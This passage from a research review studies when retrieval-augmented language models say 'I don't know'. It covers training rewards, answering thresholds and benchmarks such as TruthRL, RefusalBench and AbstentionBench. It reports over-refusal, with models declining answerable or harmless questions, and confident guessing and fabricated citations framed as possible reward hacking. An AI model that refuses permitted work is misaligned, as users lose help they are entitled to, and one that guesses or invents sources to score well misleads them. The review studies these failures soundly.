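| Wrongly declined, distractors added | 17.0 | 46.9 | 36.3 |

RSRR increased both correct answers and correct abstentions. It also roughly doubled or tripled the share of answerable questions that the model declined. Training without the relevance reward produced slightly more correct abstentions, but mostly because that model declined more questions of all kinds.

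Much of the increase in wrongful declining comes from StrategyQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions whose evidence is often implicit. With distractors added, RSRR declined 86 percent of those questions. On the other three sets, it declined an average of 20 percent, compared with 17 percent for the original model. The average in the table therefore overstates RSRR's caution on questions with explicit evidence.

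Accuracy on StrategyQA did not improve either, staying at 35 percent with the helpful documents and falling from 37 to 35 percent with distractors. The correctness reward may contribute to this, because it penalises a wrong answer and a needless abstention equally. When the model is unlikely to answer correctly, declining can therefore have a higher expected reward, even if the documents are probably sufficient.

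### Training at the point where evidence becomes sufficient

Models are especially likely to give an unsupported answer when the documents contain only half of the evidence needed. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, which trains a model on each question with four different amounts of evidence.

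For the nurse's question, the smallest context might contain only the storage advice. The next would add the limit of three tablets but not their strength. The third would add the strength, making the evidence just sufficient, and the largest would add passages that don't change the answer. The model should decline with the two smaller contexts and answer "60 mg" with the two larger ones.

The researchers built 2,400 such sets, 800 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three datasets whose questions take several facts to answer. They rejected a set if one of the smaller contexts revealed the answer or if the third context was not enough to answer the question.

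For each context, they calculated how strongly the model favoured answering:

$$s = \log p(\text{answer}) - \log p(\text{abstain})$$

Here $p(\text{answer})$ is the probability of the first word or words of the right answer, and $p(\text{abstain})$ is the probability of the marker for declining. A positive $s$ means that the model prefers to answer. The most distinctive part of the loss compares the partial context with the one that is just sufficient:

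$$\max(0,\; m + s_{\text{partial}}) + \max(0,\; m - s_{\text{sufficient}})$$

This term is zero only if the model prefers declining by at least a margin $m$ when a fact is missing, and prefers answering by at least $m$ when that fact is present. Other terms train the right output at every level and keep $s$ low for both insufficient contexts. They also penalise a loss of confidence when extra passages are added, and discourage declining on ordinary answerable questions.

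Sato and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-3B on the same questions. Answer-only training used just the sufficient contexts. A token-level baseline learned to produce a rejection marker for insufficient contexts and used that marker's probability when generating words. A question-level baseline learned to output whether it was sure before answering. The first three columns cover answerable questions, where F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference.

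| Training | Answer F1 | Unsupported answers | Wrongly declined | Unsupported answers, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 66.0 | 24.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| Boundary training | 58.4 | 8.3% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| Token-level abstention | 59.0 | 8.1% | 23.6% | 10.1% |
| Question-level abstention | 54.4 | 11.5% | 24.7% | 16.3% |

After boundary training, the model declined to answer 23 of every 100 answerable questions. It gave about 17 fewer unsupported answers and about 7 fewer supported answers than it did after answer-only training. That would be a good trade-off for drug doses, though supported answers are not always correct.

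The simpler token-level method did about as well as boundary training. It was 0.6 points worse on the unanswerable questions and slightly better on the answerable ones, but the researchers trained each model only once, so differences this small could easily come from chance. Boundary training was slightly better at making the model start to answer at exactly the right level of evidence. It did so for 80.7 percent of questions, compared with 78.1 percent. But with extra passages, it preserved the model's preference for answering in 71.9 percent of cases, compared with 90.4 percent for the token-level method. Real retrievers nearly always return extra passages, so this weakness could matter more than the small advantage.

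Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including insufficient contexts in the training data, as it did in Trust-Align. The special loss adds little that these tests could detect. The contexts were no longer than 1,400 characters, much shorter than a typical RAG system's input. Automatic procedures judged whether the answers were supported.

### Judging each document before answering

Sometimes the documents give conflicting answers. If an old Sorvadine leaflet gives a limit of 60 mg and the current one gives 40 mg, the model should treat the old leaflet as out of date and answer "40 mg" rather than decline.

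Mishra and colleagues trained models to write out a structured judgment, or trace, before answering. The model first labels each document as supporting, partially supporting or irrelevant, notes its key fact and rates its source. It then classifies how the documents relate, for example as complementary, as conflicting opinions, or as outdated and current information. Finally, it writes either a cited answer or a fixed statement that the evidence is insufficient.

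The data consist of 943 examples for training and validation, 294 of which call for declining. A panel of language models wrote the labels, and its verdicts agreed with those of human reviewers on 92 percent of a sample of 100 documents. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning, without any special reward. The test set has 736 other examples, 608 answerable and 128 unanswerable. With the longest prompt, the percentages of questions that the models declined were:

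| Model | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after | Answerable from web pages, before | Answerable from web pages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 96.1 | 29.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.2 | 100 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 98.4 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.2 | 100 | 2.2 | 8.3 |

Across all three prompt lengths, the trained models declined 89.8 to 100 percent of the unanswerable questions and 1 to 12 percent of the answerable ones, depending on the type of question. Shortening the prompt to 40 words made little difference to their results. With two methods that rely on prompting alone, models declined far fewer of the 128 unanswerable questions. They declined none when prompted to write notes on each document, and between 32 and 85, depending on the model, when given worked examples of reasoning.

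These results look far better than those of Trust-Align or RSRR, but the test may have been easier. All 128 unanswerable questions came from Trust-Align's material, which also supplied training examples of declining to answer. None of the answerable test questions did. The models could therefore have learned to recognise the style of that material, including the format of its web addresses, instead of judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

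Some evidence suggests that the trained models did more than that. When they wrongly declined an answerable question, an average of only 12 to 20 percent of its documents fully supported an answer, compared with about 42 percent for the questions they answered. So their decisions depended partly on the evidence. A test with answerable and unanswerable questions from the same source would show how much they depended on it.

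Accuracy did not clearly improve. The share of responses that gave the reference answer rose in 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, which is no better than chance. With the 40-word prompt, the share of claims that were both supported and cited rose from at most 11 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on the answerable questions that the models answered. But that prompt doesn't describe the citation format, so much of the rise may come from the models learning to cite. With longer prompts, the untuned models were often about as well grounded as the tuned ones.

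The trace itself seems to help. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on nearly the same examples without the trace, leaving only the final answers and abstentions. With the 40-word prompt, these models did worse on every measure, especially at declining only the questions they should have. But responses with a trace were about ten times as long.

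## When is saying "I don't know" better than guessing?

Most of the training methods above made models decline some questions they could have answered. If we quantify how harmful a wrong answer is relative to the value of a correct one, we can calculate the minimum confidence a model should have before it answers. "Safety" here means only avoiding false claims. Most of the studies below compare answers with a reference answer and do not check whether any document supports them.

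### The answering threshold

Let a correct answer score 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's best answer has a chance $q$ of being right, answering scores on average

$$q - L(1 - q) = (1 + L)\,q - L$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

Suppose the hospital's system is 60 percent sure that the limit for Sorvadine is 60 mg:

| Cost of a wrong answer, $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at 60% |
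|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

With $L = 0$, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the system should always answer. With $L = 3$, it should tell the nurse that it doesn't know. For a drug dose, even $L = 3$ may be too low, and $L = 9$ would raise the confidence required to answer to 90 percent.

Whoever sets the penalty $L$ also decides which answers count as wrong. A hospital that wants every claim backed by a leaflet could apply $L$ to answers that are true but unsupported. Then $q$ is the chance that the answer is both right and supported, which depends heavily on whether the documents are sufficient.

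### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, which equals coverage multiplied by the share of given answers that are wrong.

Take a system that answers ten questions with confidences of 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 55, 40, 25 and 10 percent. The answers at 60, 25 and 10 percent are wrong and the other seven are right. The three thresholds from the table above then give:

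| Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error among answered | Score, $L=0$ | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7 | 3 | 30% | **7** | 4 | −2 |
| 50% | 70% | 6 | 1 | 14% | 6 | **5** | 3 |
| 75% | 40% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Each penalty has a different best threshold, shown in bold. Plotting error against coverage for every possible threshold gives a curve. In this example, error is zero up to 50 percent coverage, rises to 17 percent at 60 percent coverage, falls to 13 percent at 80 and reaches 30 percent at full coverage. It falls between 60 and 80 percent coverage because the wrong answer given with 60 percent confidence ranks above two right ones. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curve but plots accuracy instead of error as the least confident answers are dropped.

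Changing the confidence threshold only trades the share of questions a system answers against its error rate on them, as when GopherCite declined a third of the questions. To lower the error rate without answering fewer questions, a developer has to give the model more knowledge, better documents, or a confidence estimate that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

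Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which amounts to setting $L$ to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models still make things up. They prove that if abstaining scores nothing, giving an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score, whatever the model believes. The same is true for models with a search engine when the search fails.

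Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than a fair answer with factual errors.

Some false answers originate in pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits a model to a large body of text. The model learns that "was born on" precedes a date, but it cannot infer an obscure person's birthday from patterns in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the rate of false answers after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but a developer who selects models by accuracy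 has little reason to keep that behaviour.

The version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

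GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini, but o4-mini gave nearly four times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 of the credit for a correct one. Its lower accuracy was not due to a lack of knowledge, because under a prompt that gave credit only for correct answers, it answered nearly every question and got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

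Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that existing tests state in each question the penalty for a wrong answer, as some national exams do in their instructions. A model could then guess only when wrong answers carry no penalty.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

The proof shows how a test-taker should act to get the highest score, but not that test scores made today's models behave that way. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for those scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model.

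Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, similarly objects that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of ability and a bad incentive as causes but do not separate the two empirically. He tried to do so by putting 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent in models with only pretraining to 56.7 percent in those with further training. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained-only ones.

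Both results fit the incentive account, but Naboulsi had predicted before collecting data that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. A model that has only learned to follow instructions would also produce citations when asked. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and he points out that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

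Even if incentives are to blame for guessing, test scores are only one of them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 review, notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models trained on their choices learn to score such answers higher. Fixing every public test would not remove this incentive.

Some errors remain whatever the penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. A model that has learned a common misconception may assign it 95 percent confidence and so answer even when $L = 9$. The threshold rule prevents only wrong answers in which the model has low confidence.

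### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward during training, though for short factual answers instead of citations. They trained models by reinforcement learning on CRAG, a set of questions for testing RAG systems, with an LLM judge to decide whether each answer was right. The two rewards they compared were:

| Response | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
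|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The training method is the one that Ground-GRPO uses. Within each group of responses to the same question, response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so only differences within the group matter.

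Suppose a group has two responses, an abstention and a false answer. Under the two-valued reward, both score −1, so neither differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, they score 0 and −1. The average is −0.5, so training encourages the abstention and discourages the false answer.

Now suppose a group of four has one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. This is how far each response lies from the group's average (dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes but not the signs):

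| Response | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, each | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The two-valued reward gives an abstention the same score as an error. It never favours abstaining and penalises it whenever any response in the group is correct. Abstention can therefore only decline, and in training it soon fell to almost nothing. Under the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This is the 50 percent threshold for $L = 1$, applied to the model's own attempts. If the model usually gets the question right, abstaining scores below average and training discourages it.

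These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, averaged over CRAG and three test sets that were not used in training:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning that includes "I don't know" examples | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
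| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-valued reward gave up 7.8 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 28.9 wrong ones. It is the better choice when

$$44.4 - 18.8L > 52.2 - 47.7L$$

which means when $L$ exceeds $7.8 / 28.9$, or about 0.27. So a wrong answer has to cost only about a quarter of what a correct one is worth. The figure varies by test set, from 0.18 on CRAG to 0.48 on HotpotQA, but it stays well below 1.

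TruthRL is still not good enough when the stakes are high. About 30 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. With $L = 3$ its score is $44.4 - 56.4 = -12$, so a system that declined every question would do better.

Retrieval and the three-valued reward worked well together. Without documents, the trained model answered 31.0 percent of questions correctly and 20.5 percent incorrectly. With documents, it answered more questions and gave slightly fewer wrong answers. This doesn't show that the model based its answers on the documents, because the judge checked only whether the answers were correct.

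Wei and colleagues also tried different rewards for abstaining. Moving it from 0 to −0.5 or +0.5 changes the threshold from 50 percent to 25 or 75 percent. On CRAG the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | **37.2** | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | **3.1** |

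They conclude that a reward of 0 for saying "I don't know" strikes the best balance. But they measure success by correct answers minus wrong ones, which sets the penalty for an error at $L = 1$, and a reward of 0 is designed for that penalty. If the penalty for an error is three times the credit for a correct answer, a reward of +0.5 is best, as the threshold rule predicts.

The judge's quality mattered as much as the reward. When a simple rule replaced the LLM judge during training, the model declined about 96 percent of questions and answered essentially none correctly. The rule probably rejected so many correct answers because of their wording that the model earned more reward by declining.

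TruthRL is stronger evidence for Kalai and colleagues' account than anything in their own papers. The same model, trained on the same questions, stopped abstaining under one reward and declined to answer more than a third of them under the other. This shows that such incentives can produce guessing, but it can't show how much of the guessing in commercial models they explain.

### Telling a model what an error costs

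TruthRL fixes the penalty for wrong answers during training, but a nurse would want a higher penalty than a pub quizmaster would. Stating the penalty in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would be more convenient because users could set it to suit their needs.

Current models respond only weakly, if at all, to a stated penalty for wrong answers. The *Nature* article reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at $L = 3$ and $L = 9$. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and found that higher penalties hardly increased abstention. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Most of the models in this second study were smaller, and some of the questions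 were much harder, which may explain why the two studies differ on whether models respond to the penalty. Both found that models answer far too often when the penalty is high.

An earlier attempt to train this skill also failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group that is half correct and half wrong, $L = 1$ gives rewards of 1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With $L = 9$, the rewards are 1 and −9, the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The larger penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes, and those were rare.

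He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards for the highest targets as training went on, so that huge penalties would not outweigh everything else. Users of their model set a target accuracy, which is also the answering threshold. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19 to 49 percent, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 percent. TruthRL's behavior barely changed with the target. A single model can therefore learn to adjust to the target, but its accuracy was still 9 percentage points short when the target was 90 percent.

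### Where the confidence estimate comes from

The threshold rule requires $q$, the chance that the model's answer is right, which cannot be observed directly and must be estimated. Ideally, the estimate is calibrated, meaning that 75 percent of answers given with 75 percent confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which questions to decline.

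**Repeated sampling** asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. A model that has no stable knowledge of a fact tends to give answers that conflict, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In the *Nature* article, they turned this into a simple check. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. On SimpleQA, their published scores imply these shares of all questions:

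| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. It improves the overall score, however, once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.2 to 0.5 of the credit for a correct answer, depending on the model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that the check also helps when the prompt states that errors carry no penalty, but in that condition the procedure chose the better of the two answers and never abstained, so it was a different method. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each question, and it misses any false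 answer that the model gives consistently.

**Stated confidence** takes less computation, because the model only has to output a number with its answer. This number can be far too high. Wang and colleagues tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 91 percent, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 89 percent and 50 points. Easier questions leave less room for such gaps.

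Inflated confidence levels can still be useful if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Wang and colleagues had software apply the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence and override the model's own decision about whether to answer. When penalties were high, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to just below zero. But none of the ten scored above zero, which is what a model would get by declining every question.

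**Internal signals** come from the model's own computations, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence had a correlation of −0.97 with its error rate across groups of questions sorted by confidence. When given no threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. If that confidence is well calibrated, Gemma behaves as though a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points for every point a correct answer earns. It also abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, unlike the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

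Much of this evidence comes from questions asked without documents. Retrieval may make a model's confidence less reliable, since Joren and colleagues suspect that any context at all raises it.

### Frontier models on a test that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses $L = 1$. When the test appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

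Scores have risen quickly since then. The percentages of wrong answers here follow from the other two columns:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (listed in March 2026) | 56% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (listed in March 2026) | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79% | 12% | 67 |

The two Gemini models would look equal in an accuracy table, although the newer one gave little more than half as many wrong answers. The newer model's December result is on a harder set of questions, because Artificial Analysis removed those that most models could already answer, so the accuracy figures probably understate the improvement.

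Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 57 percent (12 out of 21), so when it does not get a question right, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline or answer partially. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8 percent. Its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't know very much, so it presumably declines most questions. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful.

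Again, which leading model is best depends on $L$. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score at $L = 1$. The two Gemini 4 models give wrong answers to at most 4 percent of all questions, so they would score higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at some higher penalty. At $L = 9$, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29, which is worse than declining every question, though it might decline more often if the prompt stated that penalty.

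## How well do models decide which questions to decline?

A test of how well models decide which questions to decline must include both questions they should answer and ones they should decline. "Safety" here mostly means avoiding unsupported claims. The exception is over-refusal caused by alarming documents, a side effect of training models not to help people do harm.

Suppose the hospital tests four systems on 100 questions. The leaflets answer 70 of them and leave 30 unanswered.

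| System | Answerable, but declined | Unanswerable, but answered | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 100% |
| Answers everything | 0 of 70 (0%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 100% |
| Declines 30 at random | 21 of 70 (30%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 100% |
| Judges the evidence fairly well | 7 of 70 (10%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 30% |

The first system handles all 30 unanswerable questions correctly but none of the other 70. The third declines 30 questions, which is the correct number, but most of them are answerable. If a system ignores the evidence, its error rates add up to about 100 percent, however often it declines. A lower sum means the system is better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

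### RefusalBench

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues made unanswerable questions by damaging good material. They began with 100 questions, each with one document, that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly. A second set had another 100 questions, each with ten passages, of which at most five were relevant. The researchers then altered the question or the text in one of 176 ways, which fall into six groups. The last column shows how often the best of nine leading models declined and gave the right reason, in the set with one document:

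| Flaw | Example | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The text doesn't name the chief executive | 98.2% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 89.5% |
| False premise | The question is about a "Mars division" that does not exist | 74.4% |
| Matter of opinion | Which painting is more beautiful, given only their sizes? | 73.8% |
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be the British or the Dutch East India Company | 47.1% |
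| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries | 31.1% |

Each flaw comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a careful reader can resolve the problem, so the model should answer. For example, if a leaflet gives a limit of 60 mg for Sorvadine and lists 40 mg as the limit from an earlier edition, the answer is still 60 mg. At the two higher strengths, the model should decline. This would be the case if the leaflet gave both limits with no way to choose between them.

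Four models wrote the altered versions, and a version stayed in the test only if all four approved it. A single judge would not have been enough, because some pairs of models hardly agreed on what was acceptable (the lowest kappa was 0.06). A human expert then checked 180 items from each set and accepted 93 percent of the single-document items and 88 percent of the ten-passage items.

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, including small open ones from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. These are the error rates of the nine leading models, all from 2025 or earlier:

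| Model | One document: wrongly declined | One document: wrongly answered | Ten passages: wrongly declined | Ten passages: wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 11.6% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 10.9% | 26.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 33.0% | 11.0% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 89.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5% | 15.0% | 28.7% | 47.1% |
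| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 53.6% | 29.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 29.3% | 13.6% | 79.6% | 10.0% |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 29.3% | 15.7% | 20.7% | 53.7% |

With one document, the share of unanswerable questions a model answers and the share of answerable questions it declines add up to between 39 and 67 percent. With ten passages, the sum is between 73 and 95 percent, not far from the 100 percent of a system that ignores the evidence. GPT-4o looks very safe because it answered very few unanswerable questions, but it also declined nine tenths of the answerable ones.

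Models probably wrongly decline questions more often on RefusalBench than they would on ordinary questions, because its prompt is strict and every "answerable" item contains a slight flaw. A model that declines such an item may just be applying a stricter standard than the benchmark's.

### Fixed test sets

Muhamed and colleagues generate their questions by program because a fixed set becomes less informative over time. Its questions may stop resembling what people ask, they may become too easy, and models may learn them during training. If $\hat g$ is a model's score on a fixed set and $g_t$ is its true ability at time $t$, then

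$$|\hat g - g_t| \le \text{sampling error} + \text{drift}$$

where drift is how far the true ability has moved from what the set originally measured. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but not the drift. A model that has memorised the answers can therefore get a high score on a very large test without being any better at judging evidence. Drawing new questions for each round of testing removes the drift.

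The proof does not show how much drift affects any existing test. The two released sets are fixed, so they will have the same problem unless people use the program to make new ones. If developers train on the program's output, a model might also learn the program's 176 kinds of alteration instead of a general skill.

### Noticing a flaw and naming it

RefusalBench's best-known result is that no model reached 50 percent "refusal accuracy" with ten passages. DeepSeek-R1 came closest, at 47.4 percent. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, at 73.0 percent. But refusal accuracy counts an abstention only if the model also returns the right code for the flaw that makes the question unanswerable. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 declined 70 percent of the unanswerable questions and gave the right reason for about two thirds of those.

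GPT-4o was much better at noticing flaws than at naming them. With one document, it declined 96 percent of the unanswerable questions but gave the right reason for only 54 percent of the ones it declined. Models tend to cite missing information even when the flaw is something else. On average, they gave that reason for 82 percent of the questions whose text had the wrong level of detail. The reason given affects what the nurse does next. If it is a missing dose, she will look for another leaflet, but if it is a disagreement between two leaflets, she will check which one is current.

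A newer test suggests that noticing the flaw in a question is the harder part when models are free to search. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 multi-step questions, each with a flaw at one step. For example, a question might be "Where did the chemist who won a Nobel Prize for Sorvadine go to university?", when nobody won such a prize. The models received no instruction to abstain and could make up to eight searches.

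| Model | Right abstention, no search | Right abstention, with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

Nine of the ten models tested correctly abstained less often with search than without it. Qwen3.6-27B also answered fewer of the flawed questions with search, but in more than half of its attempts it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned nothing, so fewer correct abstentions don't always mean more made-up answers. All the models did best when the flaw was in the last step. GPT-5.4 handled 38.5 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 7.8 percent when the flaw was in the middle.

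When the models declined, they gave the right reason 85 to 98 percent of the time. That is far better than in RefusalBench, but giving the right reason was easier in the newer test, because models declined only when they had detected a problem and could explain it in their own words instead of choosing among codes. Xie and colleagues included no answerable questions, so their test can't measure whether a model declines questions it should answer.

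### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Many questions are unanswerable for reasons unrelated to retrieved documents. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. Others have answers that changed after the model's training. The rest have false premises, unclear wording, no known answer, or answers that depend on opinion. Abstention includes asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem.

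In one study, 20 models nearly always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on one set of clinical questions. Among the Llama 3.1 models, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters barely changed how often they abstained on average.

Training models to reason at length made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics, which such training is meant to improve. When the researchers deleted the facts a problem depended on, the reasoning models often invented them and calculated an answer. Raising the reasoning limit of one of the two, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems, but it did not abstain more often, and on some problems it abstained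 less.

The models often detected the problem, since their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing. In one series of models with published versions from each training stage, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded correct answers.

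Two pairs of models is a small sample, but Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they compared six model families in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were, overall, better at abstaining. When information was missing, the reasoning models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway. Extra reasoning is not always harmful, though. In RefusalBench, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 reasoning tokens changed its refusal accuracy by less than a percentage point.

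### Harmless questions and alarming documents

*COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often alarming passages make models decline harmless requests. The passages came from the Hadith and the Talmud, religious texts that scholars study and that discuss war, punishment and personal conduct in places. A model wrote questions about the texts, a retriever fetched passages for each question, and the researchers kept the cases in which a safety judge had flagged at least one passage. They then asked 13 models to perform eight tasks with the passages, including answering the question, summarising and translating.

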